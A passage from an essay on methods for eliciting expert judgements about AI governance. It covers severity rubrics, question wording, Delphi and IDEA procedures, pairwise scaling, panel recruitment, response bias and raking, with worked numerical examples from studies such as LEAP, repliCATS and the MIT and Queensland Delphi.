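| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people |
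| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

The entries in each row count as equally bad, but some of the pairings are hard to accept. Election interference is paired with a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover with a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied, so a broad risk had more ways of reaching "catastrophic" than a narrow one.

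The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but a pilot showed that some risks already cost more than that every year, so the team raised its lower limit to $100 billion and left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. Real losses fall into this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025 at nearly $21 billion, though not all of that crime involves AI. Five years at the same rate would come to about $105 billion, which counts as catastrophic. An expert could reasonably rate either the worst single year or the five-year total under this wording.

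Other surveys weigh lives against money very differently. LEAP's ninth wave asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT and Queensland rubric also uses a $100 billion threshold but pairs it with a million deaths, so the implied value of a life differs by a factor of 20,000. Presumably neither team meant to put a price on life, but the two surveys' probabilities of "major" or "catastrophic" harm refer to very different events.

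The rubric had no column for AI welfare, and the topic caused problems in other questions too. When experts said who was responsible for addressing this risk, they disagreed about whether the victims were AI systems or people. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from its low ratings that experts consider it unimportant.

Experts could instead rate each kind of harm separately and leave the weighing to readers, but they would then have to give ten ratings instead of one. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. This would probably remove the oddest pairings, but it would not settle how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, which depends more on values than on expertise.

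### Statements that nearly everyone accepts

The 2023 survey of lab practices had the opposite problem. Its agreement scale suited every statement, but respondents on average agreed with all 50. Two evaluators for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, rated the survey highly but questioned what the agreement meant. One wrote that the statements measured agreement in principle without making respondents face the trade-offs of real governance, and wondered whether the sample leaned towards people already committed to AGI safety. The other asked whether labs were simply agreeing with statements drawn from their own practices.

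The Unjournal also questions the survey's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The conclusion may well be true, but the respondents rated what labs should do, and they could almost all support a practice that every lab already follows.

Such statements are more informative when they include a drawback. Few specialists will object to audits before deployment, but more of them might object to audits that delay each release by six months. It is better still to ask experts for the longest delay they would accept for each measure. If the median answer were four months for audits and two weeks for notifying other labs, readers could compare the two directly, even though everyone supports both in principle. Delay is a poor unit for some topics, however. Publishing training details takes little time but may give away trade secrets, so a list that includes it would need a different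 unit, such as money.

### Answers reported under a different question

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at that date. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes is not a probability. The team had corrected the report by early December 2025, but copies with the old wording are still online.

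Suppose, for example, that an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The share she expects on average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. Depending on how she read the question, she could answer 20, 26 or 10, and the researchers couldn't tell which she meant.

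The team chose its unusual wording because no official record will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", while a vote among panellists gives an outcome to score the forecasts against. Karger and colleagues kept this advantage but were clearer, by asking for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. The expert in the example would answer 20%, because she expects "rapid" to win the vote only if rapid progress happens.

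Their version was also flawed, because it showed respondents the average LEAP answers, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid progress. Economists then gave answers averaging 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The close match on moderate progress may be a coincidence or a result of the economists having seen the LEAP figure, so it is weak evidence that the two panels agree.

A simple precaution is to write the headline before sending out the survey, with a blank for the number: "The median expert gave a __% chance that progress would be rapid." If the answer to the question can't fill the blank, either the question or the headline has to change. If a programme needs answers it can score, it can add a line asking for the expert's own probability.

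### Wordings that move the answer

Rephrasing a question can change the answer, even if the question is clear and the researchers report it correctly. The best-known example in AI forecasting is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The respondents' median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. According to the forum post about LEAP, the median was 69 years later when the question concerned occupations instead of tasks. This gap is about five times the 13-year shift between that survey and the one before it. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, although one of LEAP's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute that the two questions are equivalent.

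The answer format also matters, especially for small probabilities. The same post describes a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave odds in the form "one in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The LEAP author considers this a problem of measuring small probabilities rather than a framing effect in the usual sense. Either way, a programme that used percentages for one topic and odds for another could not compare the answers.

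*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five US opinion polls from 2026.

| Pollster | Date | Respondents | What the question concerned | Too fast, or slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 77% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% |
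| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Adults | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% |

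The highest and lowest figures come from polls of US adults taken about a week apart. They differ by 22 percentage points, whereas chance would account for a difference of about four, going by the published margins of error. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to stop or slow down and suggested that the pause would end, while CBS gave only the options. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, but the pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people.

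The 2023 survey of researchers suggests that experts can be swayed, though they might be harder to sway than the public because they have thought about the subject before.

### Testing the wording

In a think-aloud pilot, a few people answer the draft questionnaire while saying what they are thinking. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and adjusted their thresholds in response. Such a pilot is a good way to find terms that people misunderstand, but six people will miss a lot. If one expert in ten misreads a question, the chance of including at least one such person is 47% in a group of six and 88% in a group of 20. Corrections also need testing, as the gap in the financial scale shows.

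To measure how much a question's wording changes the answers, which a pilot can't do, the designer writes two versions and randomly assigns each expert to one. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the wording. A LEAP author says the panel is running such tests.

The groups have to be large. With 80 experts split evenly between two versions of a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference is up to 22 percentage points, as big as the gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls. With 400 experts it is about 10. A programme can get a more precise estimate of the average effect by testing the same change of wording, such as adding a stated cost, on many topics. Even a precise estimate doesn't show which version is right. If support for a measure is 80% under one wording and 60% under the other, the honest course is to report both figures.

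### Putting several panels on one scale

Even with the same wording, some panels may score more generously than others. Suppose one panel gives audits an average of 70 out of 100 for effectiveness, and another gives compute thresholds 65. Both panels also rate a linking item, such as a rule on protecting whistleblowers, which the first panel gives 60 and the second 50. The second panel seems to score about 10 points lower, so its 65 for compute thresholds corresponds to about 75 on the first panel's scale, which puts compute thresholds above audits.

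This correction assumes that the second panel is 10 points harsher on everything, but it may only be harsher on whistleblower rules. Several linking items on different subjects can test this assumption. If the gap is 10 points on one item and zero on another, no single correction is right. One item also gives too imprecise an estimate. With 40 experts in each panel and a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap of 10 has a margin of error of about 9. Each expert doesn't need to answer every linking item, but if an item's wording changes between two dates, even to improve it, its answers can no longer be used to link the panels.

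Anchoring vignettes address differences in how individual experts use a rating scale. A vignette is a short invented case that every expert rates on the same scale as the real topics. It could describe a bank whose AI system wrongly refuses loans to 2,000 people before the bank notices and compensates them. Suppose Ana rates both this case and AI-enabled fraud 4 out of 5 for severity, while Ben rates the case 2 and fraud 3. Ana's rating for fraud is higher, but only Ben considers fraud worse than the loan case. Their ratings of the loan case suggest that Ana uses higher numbers than Ben for the same severity.

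The method assumes that Ana applies the scale to the vignette the same way she applies it to fraud, and that both of them see the vignette as equally serious. The second assumption is doubtful in AI governance. If Ana rates the loan case higher because she cares more about unfair treatment, the correction removes a real disagreement along with the difference in how they use the scale. Vignettes therefore work best when they describe something with little moral weight, such as how well-staffed an agency is.

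### Making experts choose between topics

Best-worst scaling is another way to avoid generous or harsh scoring, because experts don't give scores. Each expert sees a few measures at a time and picks the most and the least effective. Nobody can call everything excellent, which would have prevented the near-universal agreement of 2023. The method also gets a lot of information from few choices. In a set of four measures, the two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the middle two. Fifteen sets of four would show an expert each of the charity's 30 measures twice. The simplest score for a measure is the number of times experts pick it as best, minus the number of times they pick it as worst, divided by the number of times it appears.

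Pairwise comparison is simpler for the expert, who sees two measures and picks one. Thirty measures make 435 pairs, too many for one expert to judge, so the designer gives each expert some of them and uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine the results. The model gives every measure a positive number called its strength. If two measures have strengths a and b, the probability that an expert prefers the first is a ÷ (a + b).

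Suppose experts compare audits, incident reporting and compute thresholds in pairs, judging which would prevent more serious incidents, with 60 comparisons per pair. Audits beat thresholds 45 to 15, and reporting beats thresholds 40 to 20. If we set the strength of thresholds at 1, audits have a strength of 3, because they beat thresholds three times as often as they lose to them, and reporting has a strength of 2. The model then predicts that audits will beat reporting in 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60% of comparisons, or 36 out of 60. If they do, a single scale describes all three measures. If reporting wins 36 to 24 instead, no set of strengths fits all three results well, perhaps because experts are using different criteria for different pairs. With real data, software finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons together, including those between measures that few experts saw side by side.

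The strengths are only relative. They could be 3, 2 and 1 whether the measures would prevent a third of all serious incidents or almost none. Including "no new law" among the options gives the scale a reference point, and asking the template question about a few of the measures shows roughly how the strengths translate into incidents prevented.

Unfamiliar topics are harder to handle. An expert who knows a lot about audits but very little about compute thresholds has to guess when asked to compare them, and may well pick the one she knows. The designer can let experts skip such pairs, but then the topics that few people understand get the fewest comparisons.

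## Choosing a procedure that can be run many times

A programme needs one procedure for all its topics, and the organisers must be able to run it as carefully on the thirtieth topic as on the first.

### Four procedures

In a one-round survey, nobody can drop out between rounds and no expert influences another, but the coordinator may be unable to tell whether an expert misread a question. For example, a survey might ask how many serious AI incidents would happen in 2030 under an incident-reporting law for every 100 that would happen without it. An expert who answers 10 may expect the law to prevent 90 incidents, or she may have misread the question and meant that it would prevent 10.

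A consensus Delphi adds rounds with feedback. Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw histograms of the ratings, followed by a summary of the written comments and the anonymous comments in full. The form already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. An unchanged answer may mean that the expert weighed the other arguments and rejected them, or just that she clicked through to the next page.

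In a Policy Delphi, the coordinator uses the second round to explore the subject further. Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels, then sent out 18 items that asked for ratings, rankings and written reasons. They looked for themes and opposing arguments in the written reasons, then wrote a second questionnaire of 12 items about more concrete policy options. They dropped the rankings because respondents had found many of the options equally important. The panel agreed on some things, notably that the EU's AI rules, whatever their technical details, will stay useful only if authorities enforce them well.

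In a Policy Delphi, somebody has to write a new questionnaire for each topic after reading the first answers, and two people would write different ones. The method is therefore good for finding out which questions a topic raises, but results from 30 topics would be hard to compare.

The IDEA protocol adds a group discussion between two private estimates. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* mentions its use in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity. A facilitator leads the discussion and helps the group clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence. Discussion works only in small groups, usually of four to seven people, so a panel of 40 has to be split into six to ten groups, each of which may develop its own view.

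### A two-hour workshop on malware

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals create malware. In its scenario, a gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company and then tries to install malware on the company's systems. Professional forecasters in another study had put the gang's chance of creating the malware without AI at 25%. Experts at a workshop estimated how access to language models at five levels of capability would change that figure.

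To describe the levels, the researchers used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for testing AI models that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. They picked five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts assumed that it was the hardest exercise the model could solve. The experts had 7.5 minutes to read about the exercise and enter a first estimate, 5 minutes for discussion, and 2.5 minutes to enter a final estimate.

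In the raw answers to the easiest exercise, five minutes of discussion narrowed the experts' estimates from a range of 25% to 75% to a range of 25.5% to 30%. The expert who had first answered 75% changed to 30%. Some of the early spread probably came from misreading, since Murray and colleagues later excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question.

On the second exercise, four experts gave final estimates between 35% and 45%, and the other three gave 27% or 28%. The organisers had divided the experts into two discussion groups. One group settled on the argument that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. The other settled on the argument that the exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles and real malware development is messy, so solving them proves little. Overall, the experts put the gang's chance of success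 at 30–35% with the models of late 2024, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

Both groups had the same materials, questions and timetable. If there had been only one group, readers would have seen either the higher or the lower estimates, with little sign that other experts might disagree. A programme with one discussion group per topic would run this risk on every topic, and readers could mistake a difference between groups for a difference between topics. Discussion also reduces statistical power, because group members' answers are no longer independent.

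The workshop had practical problems too. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so only seven answered every question. The exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Experts also wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. If facilitators answer such questions on the spot, different groups will get different answers. Facilitators should instead collect the questions in a pilot and answer them in the briefing.

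### Asking for four numbers

A second paper from the same organisation, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach from one step of an attack to the whole attack. It breaks a risk down into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate these using IDEA, and for each one they give four answers instead of one. An expert on incident reporting might answer as follows:

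| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible number of incidents with the law? | 70 |
| What is the highest plausible number? | 105 |
| What is your best guess? | 90 |
| How sure are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? | 80% |

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The expert has to imagine the law working well to give a low number, and failing or backfiring to give a high one. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) notes that giving both bounds may prompt people to look for counterarguments, but it also cites evidence against the value of this sequence.

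The fourth answer makes ranges easier to compare. If two experts both give a range of 70 to 105, but one is 50% sure of it and the other is 95% sure, the first is much less certain about the law's effect. Without the fourth answer, the coordinator would treat them as equally certain.

If each estimate takes four numbers, a risk model with 20 quantities at five levels of AI capability would require 400 numbers from each expert in each round. Murray and colleagues therefore let experts complete the two rounds in their own time, and they skip some quantities that AI could hardly change, such as a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. Even so, one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, which is partly why the team also tried simulated experts.

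Checking whether a reviewer is paying attention takes relatively little work. In one such check, researchers sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This tested only one expert, but a programme could plant an error in the background figures of a pilot briefing and count how many experts notice it. It would have to correct the error before collecting any estimates it planned to use.

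### What changes between rounds

In RAND's Delphi, experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of the 11 categories of measures by the end of the third round. News and dropout could have produced this trend, so it doesn't show that the sceptics had the better arguments. Romanosky and colleagues identified voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories.

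The study ran in January and February 2025, and a new US president took office on 20 January. Experts judging whether federal measures were feasible could well have changed their answers even without seeing feedback from the rest of the panel. To separate the effect of feedback from that of outside events, a coordinator could pick some experts at random to answer again without seeing any feedback. If their answers move as far as everyone else's, the feedback probably made little difference.

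Dropout can shift the average even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose eight of 24 experts rate a measure's feasibility at 5 and the other sixteen rate it at 2, for an average of 3. If those eight leave, the average falls to 2. RAND's summary of the study gives the size of the panel but not the number who finished, so readers cannot rule this out. To avoid the problem, a programme should measure change only among people who answered in both the first and the last round.

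The MIT and Queensland Delphi kept 214 of its 272 experts (79%) through all three rounds. If it lost the same share of its remaining panel between rounds, that share was about 11%, and a fourth round would have left about 190 people. In the Policy Delphi, 12 of the 22 first-round respondents (55%) returned for the second round. Ojanen and colleagues report 63%, but this is the share of second-round respondents who had taken part before, and doesn't measure retention because new people could also join.

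Some disagreement will remain after any number of rounds. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They think decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such methods might resolve disagreements that their Delphi could not. Rosenberg and colleagues explored the limits of the approach in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Each adversarial collaboration depends on bringing together particular opponents over a particular dispute, so the method would be hard to standardise across 30 topics. It makes more sense as a follow-up on the few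 topics where a dispute matters most to a decision.

### Whether discussion makes answers more accurate

Nobody can check most answers about AI governance, so the evidence on accuracy must come from other subjects. One useful test is to predict replication, meaning whether a published finding holds up when other scientists repeat the study. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, chose 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences that other teams had already tried to replicate. They left out ten that had been in the media, because participants might have known the results.

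Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in five groups of five for two days. Every group judged all 25 findings. Participants spent about 15 minutes reading about each finding and privately estimating the probability that it would replicate, then discussed it for about 15 minutes before making a second private estimate. Like the participants, the facilitators did not know the results, and they all used the same checklist.

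The team scored each person with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Discussion lowered the average score by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.04. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 became more accurate, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. Twenty of the 25 people improved overall.

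That improvement is real but modest, given that it took half of the participants' time. All five groups held discussions, so the test also can't show how much people would have improved by thinking again for 15 minutes without discussion.

The average of all 25 participants' final estimates was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). With so few findings, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Wintle and colleagues list earlier results for one-round surveys and for prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates.

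| Findings | One-round survey | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first project | 58% | 71% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 67% | 75% |
| Experimental economics | 61% | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |

Markets let people react to each other's views through prices. They did better than surveys in two of the projects and equally well in the other two, which suggests that some form of interaction tends to help. But IDEA's 84% is no better than the 86% from the best one-round survey. These percentages also can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different sets of findings, some of which were probably easier to judge.

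Discussion may do little to correct a mistake that all of a panel's members make. In a study of five experiments in cancer biology, 73% of experts' forecasts favoured successful replication, but none of the five replicated. Seeing colleagues' answers would have reassured an expert who expected success.

These results carry over to AI governance only in part. Experts judging a future law have much less evidence than people judging a psychology finding, who can look up the sample size and the strength of the effect. Discussion can probably still correct misreadings of the questions, as it seems to have done in the malware workshop. Whether it also makes experts better at predicting a law's effects is unknown.

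### Three thousand findings in 18 months

The 25-finding test was part of repliCATS, an Australian-led project that is the best available example of IDEA being used on a large scale. The US defence research agency DARPA was funding automated tools to predict replication and wanted human judgements to compare them with. Between 2019 and 2020, repliCATS collected judgements on 3,000 findings from 62 journals. It later added 900 findings and assessments of 200 whole papers.

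About 550 people took part in the first phase. They judged a third of the findings at three large workshops linked to conferences, and the rest in other sessions, many of them remote. At the 2019 workshop that included the 25-finding test, the organisers formed groups that mixed genders, regions, and students with non-students. Each finding took just under 30 minutes on average. If five people judged each one, the 3,000 findings took about 7,500 hours of participants' time, or 14 hours per person.

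The team could handle so many findings because the main question was always whether the finding would replicate. Everyone used one online platform with standard questions, a glossary and a definition of "successful replication". Participants earned badges for habits such as reading the guidance and giving their reasons. A question template for governance measures is meant to provide the same uniformity, although a law is harder to summarise on one screen than a psychology experiment.

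Several problems arose at this scale. Fraser and colleagues describe fatigue as the main limitation, especially since most participants were paid little or nothing. In remote sessions, people in distant time zones could not talk to each other and exchanged comments over several days, which limited the discussion. When participants chose which findings to judge, the organisers could not control the mix of people in each group.

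Each of the 3,000 findings also went to only one group, because the project could not recruit enough people for more. Given what happened in the malware workshop, this is a serious gap. If a group gave a finding a 30% chance, nobody knows whether a second group would have given it 35% or 60%. The project's 84% accuracy does not show how much groups would differ, because it comes from the separate test of 25 findings and from the average of 25 people. Fraser and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the 3,000.

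The project also collected written reasons much faster than its analysts could classify them. Participants wrote 46,408 reasons, and five analysts classified 13,901 of them, covering about a quarter of the findings. A programme that asks for reasons on every topic should budget for people to read them, or ask for reasons only on the questions where they matter most.

### What each procedure costs to repeat

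The table below compares the procedures for a topic with ten questions and 40 experts. It assumes that a question takes five minutes to answer the first time and half as long in each later round, and that nobody drops out. The two IDEA rows use the pace of the malware workshop and of repliCATS. The last column shows how many complete topics fit into 290 hours, the time 400 sessions take at the LEAP panel's pace.

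| Procedure | Time per expert | Hours per topic | Calendar time | Topics in 290 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round survey | 50 minutes | 33 | Weeks | 8 |
| Three-round Delphi | 1 hour 40 minutes | 67 | Two to three months | 4 |
| IDEA, 15 minutes per question | 2.5 hours | 100 | A day, or weeks if remote | 2 |
| IDEA, 30 minutes per question | 5 hours | 200 | A day or two, or weeks if remote | 1 |

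A Policy Delphi would take about as much of the experts' time as a two-round Delphi, but the coordinator would need extra time to write the second questionnaire.

On these figures, full IDEA takes too long to use for every question in a large programme, and the evidence for its accuracy is not strong enough to justify the time. A one-round survey is quick but leaves misread questions uncorrected. A reasonable compromise is to have every expert answer all ten questions privately in two rounds with written feedback, and to hold a discussion on only the two most important ones. If each discussion adds 15 minutes, an expert spends an hour and three-quarters on the topic. The programme can then cover four topics in 290 hours, as many as with a three-round Delphi.

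The 40 experts should discuss those two questions in several separate groups, so that readers can see how much the groups differ. The coordinator should also publish the first-round answers, which amount to a one-round survey at no extra cost. If the discussions go badly on one topic, its first-round answers can still be compared with those on other topics.

### What to fix in writing

Small changes to the procedure add up over dozens of topics. One coordinator writes a longer briefing because the subject is complicated, and another adds a round because the experts are close to agreement. Each decision is sensible alone, but together they make the topics harder to compare. This table gives examples of rules a programme could write down before its first topic.

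| Item | Example of a rule | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 600 words, with the best evidence on each side | Briefings get longer, or experts spend less time on them |
| Rounds | Two, held two weeks apart, whatever the answers | Contested topics get an extra round |
| Feedback | A histogram of all answers, then every comment in random order | Summaries start to leave out minority views |
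| Facilitator script | Read out the question, ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates, stop after ten minutes | One facilitator's groups change their answers more than other groups do |
| Consensus rule | At least 80% of final answers within one point of the median | Someone changes the threshold after seeing the results |

The number of rounds should be fixed in advance. If the coordinator stops as soon as experts agree, the most disputed topics get the most rounds, and the experts on those topics face the most pressure to give in. Fraser and colleagues count IDEA's fixed end point as an advantage because it avoids "consensus by fatigue".

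The consensus rule can change which items count as having reached consensus. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares of responses for the two answers at one end of a five-point scale, such as "likely" and "very likely", and called the total low consensus above 60%, medium above 70% and high above 80%. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% to fall within one point of the median and a certain share to fall exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in their methods section but more than 50% in their supplementary material. An item with 55% of its ratings on the median could therefore pass under the supplementary material's rule but fail under the one in the methods section.

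Suppose 15% of experts rate a measure 3, 45% rate it 4 and 40% rate it 5. This counts as high consensus under the first rule, because 85% chose 4 or 5, but as no consensus under the second, because only 45% chose the median rating of 4. Now suppose 65% rate another measure 3 and nearly everyone else rates it 2 or 4. This counts as consensus under the second rule but not under the first. If two topics used different rules, readers could misjudge which topic divided the experts more.

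Even a fixed rule for consensus can favour some kinds of answer. In the MIT and Queensland study, 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those at "moderately vulnerable". Reporting only the consensus items would therefore leave out most of those rated "moderately vulnerable". It is safer to publish the full spread of answers for every topic and label the items that reached consensus.

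Private first estimates help the coordinator find the source of drift. If experts' first answers become steadily more favourable to regulation from one topic to the next, the cause may be the topics, the briefings or the choice of experts. It is unlikely to be the discussions, which come later. If the first answers stay steady but the changes after discussion grow, the coordinator should look at the facilitators and the feedback. This check is weaker when a group handles many questions in one sitting. Wintle and colleagues point out that a particularly pessimistic group could affect its members' first estimates later in the same workshop.

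Their five groups also show how quickly practice can vary, even with a common checklist. Some groups completed each finding before starting the next, while others gave first estimates for three to five findings and then discussed them together. Some shared large rooms that may have been noisy. The team was able to allow for differences between groups in its analysis because all five had judged the same findings. In a programme where each facilitator handles a different topic, no analysis can separate the facilitator's effect from the topic's. The coordinator should therefore assign facilitators to groups at random and have each facilitator work on several topics.

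## Recruiting experts and dividing the topics among them

A programme with 24 topics and 40 experts on each has 960 places to fill. There is no register of AI governance experts, so the designer has to decide who qualifies, find enough of them, persuade them to take part and assign them to topics.

### Who counts as an expert

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone who had worked for at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI research lab or a policy think tank, or had made at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. An outsider could check most of this against a CV. Of the 272 people who qualified, 269 had the work experience and three qualified through research alone. Requiring both would have left 228.

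LEAP instead recruited prominent experts. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they drew on highly cited authors, contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies and think tanks, and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. This suits a panel meant to show what influential experts expect. It is a weaker basis for asking how many flaws an audit finds, because the people who carry out audits may publish little and seldom appear on such lists.

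The World Health Organization (WHO) faced the same difficulty when it needed to estimate how much disease people catch from food rather than from water, animals or each other. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, did not select experts on publications alone, because that would have excluded public-health field workers and food-safety staff in developing countries. The equivalents in AI governance are model testers at small firms, inspectors at regulators and compliance staff at AI companies.

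One definition of an expert is also unlikely to suit every topic. For audits, the rule could require participation in two outside tests of a model, or five years of work on safety audits in another industry. For the chance that Congress passes a law, it could require two years of work on federal legislation. Designers who write these rules before collecting names will be less tempted to shape them around people they already know.

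### From a list of names to a panel

A sampling frame is the list of people the designer might invite. LEAP built one for four professions. The first version listed 1,773 people, but too few of them took part, so the team extended it to 4,013.

| Profession | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
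| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Industry staff were about a third as likely to take part as policy specialists, even though Murphy and colleagues nearly tripled the number they approached. Extra invitations bring in more people but don't change why some engineers accept and others decline. The team therefore kept the initial frame to represent the target population. The extended frame would have misrepresented it, since some of the extra invitations went to think tanks where few people had replied the first time.

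LEAP also took referrals, which led to 172 more invitations. Recruiting through participants' contacts, known as snowball sampling, tends to bring in people who think alike, so LEAP asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Referrals presumably account for most of the difference between the 280 participants in the table and the 339 experts on the whole panel.

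The MIT and Queensland team recruited through its own database, referrals, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. It could track invitations only for the database and referrals, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists, 40% of the total, came through the form and professional networks. This group has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

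A programme can avoid the problem by giving each recruitment route its own link and keeping a log. For every person on the sampling frame, the log should show the source of the name, the person's profession, employer type and country, the invitation date, the reply and any reason for refusing. The designer has to look up these details for people who decline too, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the panel with.

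The log also helps a programme plan how many invitations to send. To end up with 240 experts, it would need about 1,200 invitations at the MIT and Queensland team's tracked rate, but about 3,400 at LEAP's. LEAP's rate may be lower because it asks experts to complete a survey every month for years.

Some studies add quotas. *Priority indicators for evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs*, a Delphi study, accepted at most four experts per country, first come, first served. A cap stops one country from dominating, but taking the first four favours the keenest volunteers. Drawing lots among the volunteers would be fairer and cost nothing. Caps also don't bring in people who never applied. Of the 211 MIT and Queensland panellists whose region is on record, 79% came from North America or Europe and two came from Africa. Changing that would have required a deliberate search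 for experts in the underrepresented regions.

### Who says yes

Because LEAP had a sampling frame, it could compare its volunteers with the people it set out to recruit. The volunteers were slightly younger but similar in gender and education. The larger differences were in affiliation. Among respondents to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees.

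People with ties to effective altruism were roughly 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, and lab staff were about 40% as likely. LEAP defines a tie broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk and anyone the movement has funded in the past. Excluding these people would make little sense, because they have much of the expertise that a governance programme needs. They may have been more willing to accept because LEAP's funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement.

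How much this matters depends on how far the groups disagree. Suppose 80% of experts with such ties support a licensing law for AI developers, and 50% of the others do. Support would be about 54% among the invitees (0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 50%) and about 58% in the panel (0.28 × 80% + 0.72 × 50%). The 30-point gap between the groups moves the total by only about four points, but that would be enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked measures.

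### Raking, and what it cannot repair

Pollsters correct for known imbalances by giving some answers more weight than others. LEAP used raking, a common method that adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time until the panel matches its targets on all of them.

A panel of 100 experts might include 30 with ties to effective altruism and 10 who work at labs, with four people in both groups. Suppose the targets are 15% with ties and 20% at labs. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. To meet the first target, we halve the weight of the 30 with ties and raise the weight of the other 70 to 1.21. Lab staff now make up 9.3% of the total weight. To bring them to 20%, we multiply their weights by 2.15 and everyone else's by 0.88. This raises the share with ties to 15.8%, so we alternate the two adjustments until both targets are met.

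| Group | Experts | Final weight of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
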